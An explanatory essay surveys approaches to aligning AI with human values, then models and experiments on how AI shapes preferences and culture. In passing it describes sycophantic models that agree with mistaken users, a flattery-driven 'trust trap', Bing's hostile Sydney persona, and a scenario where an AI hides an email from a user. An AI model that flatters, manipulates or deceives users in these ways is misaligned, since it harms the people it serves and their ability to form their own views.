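Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments matter whatever developers want an AI to follow. If the AI follows people's preferences, those people may want it to take debunking arguments into account. If it follows a vote, someone may object to counting preferences that come from hostility to outsiders. If it follows a moral theory, a debunking argument may weaken the reasons for believing that theory. A global argument like Street's still applies if developers tell the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction also expresses a value.

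Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little. People could later correct an AI that wrongly kept a harmless prejudice, but there might be nobody left to correct one that wrongly dropped the belief that early death is bad.

A similar argument can apply to culture. Rigoli and Lennon's work on how culture shapes what people find rewarding supports the causal premise. Whether the other premise holds depends on how the value spread. Conformist learners would have spread the opposite custom just as readily if it had started with the majority, so their later agreement is no evidence that the custom is right. Agreement is better evidence for a view that spread because people heard the arguments against it and still found it convincing.

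Cultural debunking arguments can also apply to values that evolutionary ones don't challenge. If natural selection did not give people their concern for everyone's good, they probably learned much of it from parents, preachers, teachers and books, whose influence depends on prestige and conformity as well as argument. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that people can recognise the value of universal benevolence by reasoning. But if people accept it only because admired people taught it, their belief is as open to debunking as a belief in partiality.

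Neither kind of debunking works against a simple taste. A girl who likes coffee because her brother drinks it is not mistaken about anything. Debunking should therefore change what an AI learns only when a preference rests on a belief that could be mistaken. For example, a food taboo may rest on the belief that a dish is unclean.

### The norms of communities

An AI could instead follow the norms of the community it serves. One argument for this comes from cultural evolution. Hunters can converge on a good arrow length that none of them could explain, and a community may similarly keep an inheritance custom that prevents quarrels its members no longer remember. The argument is weaker for customs because it is harder to see whose customs work best than whose arrows do.

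Kazeev and Phan describe three forms of pluralistic alignment that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Suppose 70% of a population thinks parents should have a say in whom their children marry. An AI with Overton pluralism would present the range of reasonable views. One with distributional pluralism would favour parental involvement in about 70% of its answers. One with steerable pluralism would answer from whichever perspective it was told to adopt.

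Bravansky and colleagues, who found that the format of a question changes GPT-4o's answers, argue that cultural alignment should be a two-way process. Developers would examine which values people's interactions with an AI bring out, not only try to install a fixed set. This could fit an AI to local life better than using survey averages would. But people who already have influence in a community may also have the most say in how it uses the AI.

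An AI that follows a community's preferences could also enforce its majority's prejudices. Kazeev and Phan calculate that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find majorities against accepting homosexuality. All of them might live with an AI that follows such a majority, including gay people and the minority in each country who disagree.

Defenders of pluralism reply that they never meant to include every view. Sorensen and colleagues allow for safety restrictions and for excluding unreasonable responses. But somebody has to decide which responses are unreasonable, and the community's own norms cannot settle that, because those norms are themselves in question.

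### Counting opinions that people copied

Suppose 105 villagers vote on which of two wells is safer, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they instead belong to five families of 21 and everyone votes as the head of their family does, the majority is right only when at least three of the five heads are. That happens 68% of the time, so treating the 105 votes as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

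Most people copy only partly. If there are *n* opinions and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as the average of about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only about 5.0. To find out how many independent judgements lie behind a widespread belief, researchers need to know how people came to hold it. They can't infer this from agreement alone, since people who each tested the wells might agree just as closely.

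Whether to discount copied opinions depends on why we are counting them. If the villagers are judging which well is safe, copied votes add little evidence. If they are saying which well they would enjoy using because their friends meet there, each person's wish matters even if it was copied. Many moral surveys mix the two. Someone who agrees that children should obey their parents may be judging that obedience makes families better off, or may want to live in a family where children obey. An AI could ignore a sincere wish if it treated the answer only as a judgement, or mistake a widely copied error for a well-supported conclusion if it treated the answer only as a wish.

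The same problem affects groups of AIs. Dale and Saad propose giving power to a "parliament" of varied AIs that can act only when most or all of them agree, and they see a case for having its members reason and vote independently. If each of three AIs independently had a 10% chance of approving a harmful action, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. If they shared the same flaw, all three might approve it 10% of the time. Dale and Saad's example uses three copies of GPT-4, each given additional training to have a different moral outlook. The copies might argue differently but still have the same blind spots.

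### What people would want after reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should follow what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than doing what he says. The same reasoning might apply to a society that punishes people for a disease because it mistakenly believes they brought it on themselves.

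It is easy to see what Fred would want if his one mistaken belief were corrected, but much harder to say what he would want after years of learning and discussion, because that may depend on what he learns first and from whom. The condition that people "had grown up further together" also gives them more time to conform to one another, so they could agree after reflection because they followed an early majority rather than because they understood more.

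A defender of using humanity's extrapolated wishes could require that people reach the same conclusion from many different starting points and in many different orders. That would rule out agreement that depends on who was in the majority at the start, though it might leave an AI with little to act on. Nobody can run this test yet, so if an AI claimed to know what those wishes were, people would have to take its guess on trust.

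In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich suggests that people can begin to test their own goals by asking whether each goal serves them or only the genes or memes that produced it. The craving for sugar helped our ancestors' genes to spread when food was scarce, but it now harms many people who have it. Contraception limits the spread of people's genes but often serves the people who use it. A chain letter that threatens bad luck keeps circulating because people copy it, though copying it does nothing for them.

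Stanovich gives rules for deciding which memes to accept. People should avoid those that harm them physically, accept beliefs only if they are true, and be wary of desires that would prevent them from adopting other goals later. They should also avoid memes that resist evaluation, such as a doctrine that treats doubt as a sin.

The test does not depend on memetics. A custom need not consist of units that copy themselves for us to ask whether it would persist even if it did its followers no good. A more serious objection is that people must judge what is good for them using values that genes and culture also gave them. Stanovich replies with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank while standing on the others. This seems to describe correctly how people revise their values, but two groups who revise their values this way could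 still end up with different ones.

### Standards that fit an AI's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right starting point. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which cannot be measured on a common scale. Suppose a student can't decide between a career in music and one in law. If the two were equally good to her, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but often it would not. A reward model cannot represent this case because it gives each option a single score, so either one career scores higher or the two tie and any improvement to law breaks the tie. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* also argues that preference is an inadequate definition of human values, but looks for a better one in the psychology of emotion and learning.

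Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good doctor follows professional norms rather than prescribing whatever a patient asks for or whatever would please the most people. An AI that gives medical advice could likewise follow norms about evidence, consent and confidentiality. Different AIs could follow different norms, so people would not need to agree on a single set of values for all of them.

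Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values might negotiate harmful standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the people who would be harmed are also stakeholders and can refuse to agree. The right to refuse protects them only if they have a real say and do not already accept the harm as normal. A widow who expected no medical care might agree to an AI that offers her none, so the role-based approach still has the problem of adaptive preferences.

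### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan would set some standards in advance. They want every AI to aim at competence while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, and to adapt to local values only within those limits. Honesty is a constraint, so an AI may not be dishonest to get a better outcome. For example, it could not exaggerate a patient's chances of recovery to get her to take her medicine, even if this worked.

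The best argument for such a floor is that approval can reward the wrong things. Models that learn from people's ratings tend to agree with users who are mistaken, because people like agreement. Kazeev and Phan would instead check accuracy against events, competence against results, and honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true. They would test lawfulness by checking whether rules apply predictably and impersonally.

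One could object that these standards come from a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence of the floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that each standard has an external benchmark, which norms about gender or sexuality lack. They add that people need accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal. This argument works well for accuracy but less well for honesty, since people can often achieve their goals by lying.

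This reply creates another problem. Kazeev and Phan want the floor to keep AIs from endorsing caste segregation. But they also say an AI may adapt to any value on which no external benchmark favours one side, as long as it remains accurate, competent, honest and lawful. An AI could describe segregation accurately and a state could enforce it predictably, so to exclude it the floor would need something like a principle of equal respect, which has no obvious external benchmark.

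Even with the floor, an AI still needs to know people's preferences. Kazeev and Phan accept that a competent AI has to know the user's goal before anyone can measure its success. They also concede that an AI's standards of honesty can be only somewhat stricter than its society's, because people would stop using an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. The AI may therefore write the pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial.

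### Deference to elders

Suppose Asha, who is 24, has a job offer in a distant city. Her parents want her to stay, and most people in her community believe adult children should obey their parents. Asha tells an AI she will do as her parents wish. Her parents then secretly ask the AI to hide an email saying the offer is still open.

| Approach | Asha asks for help with her decision | Her parents ask the AI to hide the email |
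|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Checks that she means it, then helps her decline | Depends on whether she wants her parents to control what she hears, and how much their wishes count |
| Evolved core | Looks for a way to satisfy both her attachment to her family and her urge to explore | Gives no clear answer |
| Community norms | Tells her what most people around her would do, and perhaps what others think | May agree if the community accepts such secrecy |
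| Reflection | Considers whether she would still defer if she knew more and had lived elsewhere | Refuses unless she would approve on reflection |
| Role-based norms | Explains her options as a good adviser would, and leaves the choice to her | Refuses if it is her adviser; less clear if it serves the whole family |
| Fixed floor | Gives accurate advice that takes account of her family's needs | Refuses, because hiding the email would be dishonest |

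In the first situation, several approaches could lead to much the same conversation. Even Kazeev and Phan, who are the least willing to follow local values, say that advice is incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. The approaches differ more sharply when the parents make their request, because an AI can then serve the parents only by keeping information from Asha.

Asha's deference may be partly adaptive. If her parents have no pension, they may need her nearby, and the custom may have spread because most families were in the same position. If her parents received a pension, her choice would test whether she values obedience itself or only wants them to be safe. If she still wanted to stay, her wish would be no less her own because of how the custom spread.

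If the AI surveyed her community, it would also have to consider that people who defer to their elders may report their elders' opinions as their own. A hundred answers in favour of staying might reflect the judgement of a few grandparents, even if all hundred people sincerely want to live by it.

An AI could combine parts of these approaches. It could follow Asha's present wishes and still refuse to deceive her. It could also ask what she would choose if her parents had a pension, without acting on its own guess at her answer.

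## How AI changes the transmission of preferences

Talking to an AI about the job offer may also change what Asha wants. If the developer later trains on her conversations, or she writes online about her decision, the next AI will learn from her new preference and advise other people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this feedback loop, in which AIs learn from people and people learn from AIs, entrenches the beliefs and values users already hold. At worst, it would lead to value lock-in, where people's values stop adapting because something, such as an AI, holds them to earlier values.

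### A role model that millions of people share

An AI does not fit neatly into vertical, oblique or horizontal transmission. Much of what it learned comes from the writing of older generations, but users of any age can question it as they would a friend. Its biggest difference from earlier role models is how many people can consult it. Books and broadcasts also reach millions, but their audiences cannot raise an objection and get a reply.

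Chance changes customs more when many people learn from the same source. If learners copy people at random, drift typically moves an evenly split custom by about ten percentage points per round in a village of 25, but hardly at all in a large country, where millions of separate choices average out. Now suppose that a fifth of learners follow one AI, which gives everyone the same answer, and that its chance of favouring a variant equals the variant's share of the population. Any two learners both follow the AI with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so their choices have a correlation of 0.04. Even a huge population then drifts as much as 1/0.04 = 25 independent learners would, which is as much as the village.

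Training can also favour the majority. In one case, 69% of raters preferred answer *x*, and the trained AI gave *x* to almost everyone. If one learner in ten follows such an AI and the rest copy someone at random from their own group, the share who prefer *x* rises from *p* to *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) in each round. After ten rounds, a group that started at 69% reaches 89%, and a group that started at 20% reaches 72%. An AI that both groups consult makes them more alike, whereas conformist bias can keep them different because each group follows its own majority.

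An AI that remembers each user could have a different effect, by holding people to their own past preferences rather than the majority's.

### A model of people and their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind study this possibility with a mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In the model, everyone has a personal AI assistant, and each person's values are a point in a space with many dimensions. One dimension might run from putting family duty first to putting independence first.

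On any one dimension, let *V* be the user's value, *M* the AI's record of it, and *E* the value that best suits the user's circumstances. In each step they change as follows:

*M*′ = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

*V*′ = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *s*(*V̄* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + a small random change.

The AI updates its record at the learning rate λ. The user's value moves towards that record at rate α, towards the average value of the people she knows, *V̄*, at rate *s*, and towards what suits her circumstances at rate *w*. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust, and so be influenced by, an AI that closely reflects their values. The name is a little misleading, since α measures only how strongly the AI's record influences the user.

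Suppose *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, perhaps because technology keeps changing how people live, and everyone has the same values and circumstances. Nobody then differs from their friends, so the social term is zero. Eventually *V* and *M* also move at speed *v*. For the record to do so, λ(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the record trails the user by *v*/λ and pulls her back by α*v*/λ in each step. Her own movement is therefore

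*v* = *w*(*E* − *V*) − α*v*/λ,

which gives a lag behind her circumstances of

*E* − *V* = *v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*.

Tomašev and colleagues derive the same formula for a single user. With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the record trails the user by 0.2 and pulls her back by 0.04 per step. To keep moving at 0.01 per step, she has to move forward 0.05 per step by learning from her circumstances, which requires her to be 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 behind them. Without the AI, she would be 0.1 behind. The table shows the lag for other values of α and λ.

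| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that social influence has no effect on a population's average value if everyone faces the same circumstances and people influence each other equally, so influence from friends does not solve the problem in that case.

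### Trust traps and slow recovery

A user may not notice how far her values have fallen behind her circumstances. In the model, people judge an AI by how well it matches their own values, and use it with probability exp(−γ*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their values, *V*, and the AI's record of them, *M*. In the example *d* is 0.2, regardless of how strongly the AI influences her. With γ = 5, the default in the simulations, she uses the AI 82% of the time, although her values are 0.5 behind her circumstances and the AI's record is 0.7 behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it harder to escape. If the AI's agreeable manner makes *d*² seem half as large, she uses it 90% of the time.

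The researchers simulated 1,000 people with values on 60 dimensions. Stronger AI influence left people further from the values that suited them when circumstances changed steadily, and slowed their recovery when circumstances changed suddenly, especially if α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After one extreme change, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 remained far from the values that suited them for the remaining 120 steps of the run, and kept using their AIs throughout.

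"Lock-in" is a strong word for this, because the delay is long but not permanent. The researchers also prove that the model always settles, and that once circumstances stop changing, the AI's record catches up with the user and stops holding her back. With the numbers in the example, a person would take about 130 steps to make up 90% of the distance after a sudden change, compared with 22 without the AI. A step has no set length in the model, so it could be a day or a year.

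Some extensions of the model produce larger effects. If a user learns about her circumstances half directly and half through the AI's record, her lag in the example rises from 0.5 to 1.2. Institutions may adapt to what people value, so people who change slowly also slow institutional change. If institutions move towards people's average values at a rate of 0.1, society without the AI changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, and society with the AI changes at a sixth of that speed.

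Another extension adds fixed values that a developer chooses for every AI. Suppose a value of +1 suits one group's circumstances, −1 suits another's, and the developer chooses 0. If each AI's record moves towards the developer's value as fast as towards the user's, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never meet.

None of these numbers comes from measurements of real people. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that they assume people should adapt to every change in circumstances. If a society were abandoning human rights, an AI that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights. The model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out young people who grow up with new values and have no earlier record to hold them back. Heavy use would presumably give an AI more influence, but α stays the same however much people use the AI.

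The most doubtful assumption is that a personal AI pulls people only towards their own past views. In most experiments on AI persuasion, the AI moved people away from those views.

### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a further experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from the same firm to get people to donate real money to charity. The conversations were in writing, which may have disadvantaged canvassers used to talking face to face.

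Tomašev and colleagues cite several earlier experiments. In 2025 Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was talking to. In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues had people write with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy question, and the writers' views shifted.

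The co-writing experiment is probably closest to everyday use, because people wanted help with a text rather than a debate. The conspiracy experiment is the best evidence of a lasting effect, but it counts against the idea that AIs only entrench what users already believe. Most of these studies measured beliefs or opinions about policy. Someone who donates after learning what a charity achieves may have cared about its cause all along, so the donation does not show that the AI changed what she cares about.

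*The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports that in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. We would expect this if people were becoming more alike by learning from the AI. But a new version may also attract different users, or lead people to use it mainly for the tasks it does better. What users ask about may also be a poor guide to what they value.

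*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a finding that AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse as a group. A writer can accept an AI's suggestions without her own taste changing, but her readers may come to expect the resulting style.

### Transmission chains with language models

Researchers also study what happens when language models learn from each other's output. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains that information passed along a chain of learners should in theory drift away from the original evidence and towards what the learners already expect. People's expectations differ and may partly cancel out, but copies of one language model share the same expectations, so a small bias can add up. If each copy had a 5% chance of turning a blunt refusal into a polite one, and none did the reverse, about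 46% of blunt refusals would survive 15 retellings.

Language models may also have biases like ours. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) cites a paper by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who found human-like content biases in chains of language models. An AI that summarises the news might then favour the kinds of story people already pass on too readily. The 2025 paper is about a more welcome possibility, that people will learn something useful from a machine and keep passing it on.

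In such experiments, a distortion caused by the instructions could look like a general tendency of language models unless researchers compare different instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a repeat of an earlier "telephone game", in which 15 copies of GPT-3.5 passed a text from one to the next. The researchers ran it with three sets of instructions, one of which did not mention accuracy.

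Newer designs include people. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes chains of language models in which human readers judge the final text, and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses chains to study how people and AIs should divide the work of writing. These designs come closer to the feedback loop, but they leave out the step in which developers train a new AI on what people learned from the old one.

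Microsoft's Bing Chat gives some idea of that step. In early 2023 it sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive or hostile. Users posted these conversations and journalists wrote about them, so they became part of the text that later models learned from. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, report that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, behave the same way. A pattern this distinctive, like the mistaken words of "Auld Lang Syne", is good evidence of copying. But a model that imitates Sydney on request has not necessarily acquired Sydney's apparent preferences.

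### Whether culture still needs human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human welfare because every belief and custom has needed people to carry it, and that AI could remove this constraint. Useful customs, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ones could spread too, but a custom that ruined its community usually disappeared along with it. This protection was never complete, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, but it limited how destructive a culture could become.

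In Dawkins's example of celibate priests, celibacy can spread only while there are priests to teach it, but an AI could keep teaching it after the last priest had died. Books can also outlast the people who believed them, but people have to choose to reprint and recommend them. AIs could increasingly do the writing, recommending and even much of the reading. The ideas that spread best might then be those that AIs process and pass on easily, whatever their effect on people.

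Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over these roles willingly. AIs can offer patience and affection many people find hard to get from others, and they produce stories and songs cheaply. As more of social life passes through AIs, avoiding them becomes harder. AIs could also test far more variations of a message than any preacher or advertiser and find out what people can't resist before societies learn to guard against it.

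The mildest outcome they describe resembles that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have more tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might similarly flourish but have little influence on the direction of the wider culture. At the other extreme, AIs could keep an ideology going even if it destroyed the people who followed it.

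The historical part of the argument is plausible but weaker than it appears. Competition between communities removes customs that destroy a community, but not those that only make many of its members miserable. Slavery, for example, lasted thousands of years in societies that prospered. The competition is also slow, so it may have offered little protection against a harmful idea that spread within a few years.

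AI culture also still depends on people. Developers train AIs on people's ratings and sell them to human customers, who can leave if they dislike the result. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people often buy things that harm them, and that their spending will have less influence if AIs take over most of their work. People do already buy cigarettes, but the second point is a forecast about the economy, and the most alarming version of the cultural argument depends on it.

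*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people could lose some control long before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. A person who reliably gets whatever an AI has taught her to want may have lost some control over setting her goals, even though she achieves all of them. Some critics object that humanity never controlled its culture and so has no control to lose, an objection the paper mentions in a general form. The critics have a point about culture as a whole, since nobody planned the English language, but individuals and communities do set goals, and it matters whether they still can.

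### Memetic capture

Farlow, Rush and Ceruti had already connected memes with AI safety in 2022. As participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, they proposed that an AI might have a "memetic objective". Researchers already distinguished the goal that training rewards from the goal a trained AI pursues, and the memetic objective would be a third goal, the spread of ideas through AIs. The proposal was speculative and took the metaphor of the selfish meme too literally. Sydney spread through news stories and training data even though no human or AI had the goal of spreading it.

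Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) is more concerned with the people who use AIs. He defines memetic capture as AIs gradually taking over how culture is produced, selected and passed on, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer tell that this has happened. AIs can displace human writers and artists, decide what people see, or replace the friends and advisers who help people work out what they value. Despite its name, the theory is about cultural variants, like Boyd and Richerson's, and does not require memes that copy themselves.

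His main argument is that cultural capture is hard for the people affected to notice. People notice when they lose a job or a vote, but they may feel no loss if an AI changes what they want. This is a good reason not to rely only on complaints, as with the widows near Calcutta. But people also feel no loss after many harmless changes, such as coming to like a new kind of music. If contentment counted as a sign of capture, no evidence could count against the theory. Researchers would need to measure how well people are doing without relying on how satisfied they are.

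Sahoo proposes an index that combines four numbers: the share of attention that goes to works made mainly by people, the share of decisions about what to distribute that are made by people, the share of social time people spend with each other rather than with AIs, and the diversity of AI-made culture compared with human culture. With equal weights and values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the index would be 0.65.

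The index measures who takes part in culture better than it measures whether people benefit. Young people who learned a dying language from an AI tutor would lower their community's score for social time, even though the tutor might save the language. Sahoo partly acknowledges another weakness, which is that the diversity score would rise to its maximum if human culture became as uniform as the AI's.

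### Remedies

Tomašev and colleagues suggest making the AI adapt. Their formula lowers the AI's influence while the user is out of step with her circumstances, and restores it afterwards:

dα/d*t* = −ηα(*V* − *E*)² + κ(α₀ − α).

Here α₀ is the normal influence, η is how strongly a gap reduces it, and κ is how fast it returns. If α₀ = 0.2, η = 1 and κ = 0.1, a lasting gap of 0.5 would reduce α to about 0.06. In a simulation, this reduction let people move away from their old values, but the AI's outdated record later pulled them part of the way back. Raising λ at the same time prevented this return.

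However, no AI can observe *E*, so somebody has to decide which values suit the times. A government that did so could use the same mechanism to loosen people's attachment to values it disliked. Simply updating the record faster avoids this problem and cuts the lag in the table from 0.5 to 0.14. But an AI that follows every change also follows passing moods. If a smoker who had resolved to quit craved a cigarette one evening, a fast record might treat the craving as her new preference, while a slow one would preserve her resolution.

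A faster record also doesn't help when an AI gives everyone the same answer. For that, people need several sources. In the example where a fifth of a country's learners follow one AI, drift moves an evenly split custom by about ten percentage points per round. If those learners were divided equally among ten independent AIs, drift would move it by about three. But real AIs are unlikely to be independent, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. If the ten AIs' answers had a correlation of 0.8, the custom would still move by about nine points, so ten brands of assistant may add very little diversity.

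Sahoo wants to protect diversity by law. Citizens' assemblies would set binding rules for AI companions, tutors and similar products, and developers would need approval before releasing a new kind of product. Assembly members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities. This would give communities a say before they come to depend on a product. It would also delay useful products, and Sahoo admits that organised interests could take over an assembly, or that its rules could fix a community's identity in one form. He thinks an assembly should also have the right to knowingly let AIs play a larger part in its culture, even if his own index would then fall.

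Kanwal and Tran ask instead which changes in a person's preferences an AI may bring about. They reject the goal of having no influence because they consider it impossible. They also find an earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues too cautious. Under that proposal, an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference the person might have. Hardly any action would pass this test, so the AI would almost always have to do nothing. Even a cooking lesson could fail, because the pupil might have become someone who hated cooking.

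Kanwal and Tran instead propose several limits on how an AI may change people. One is inner coherence, which means that an AI should not create too much conflict over time among a person's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of their identity, and broader values. This would count against an app that keeps a student scrolling when she wants to become a doctor. But some conflict is worth having. For example, a widow who had learned not to expect medical care might feel no conflict until somebody suggested that she deserved it.

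Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the result in retrospect. This would exclude influence that people later regret, but an AI could meet the requirement by changing the person who judges it. Suppose one AI persuades Asha to take the job and she comes to love the city, while another persuades her to stay and she comes to love life near her parents. She would approve of either AI afterwards. Kanwal and Tran's further limits, on manipulation and false beliefs, would stop an AI from hiding the email about the job, but they provide no obvious way to choose between two honest AIs that drew her attention to different facts.
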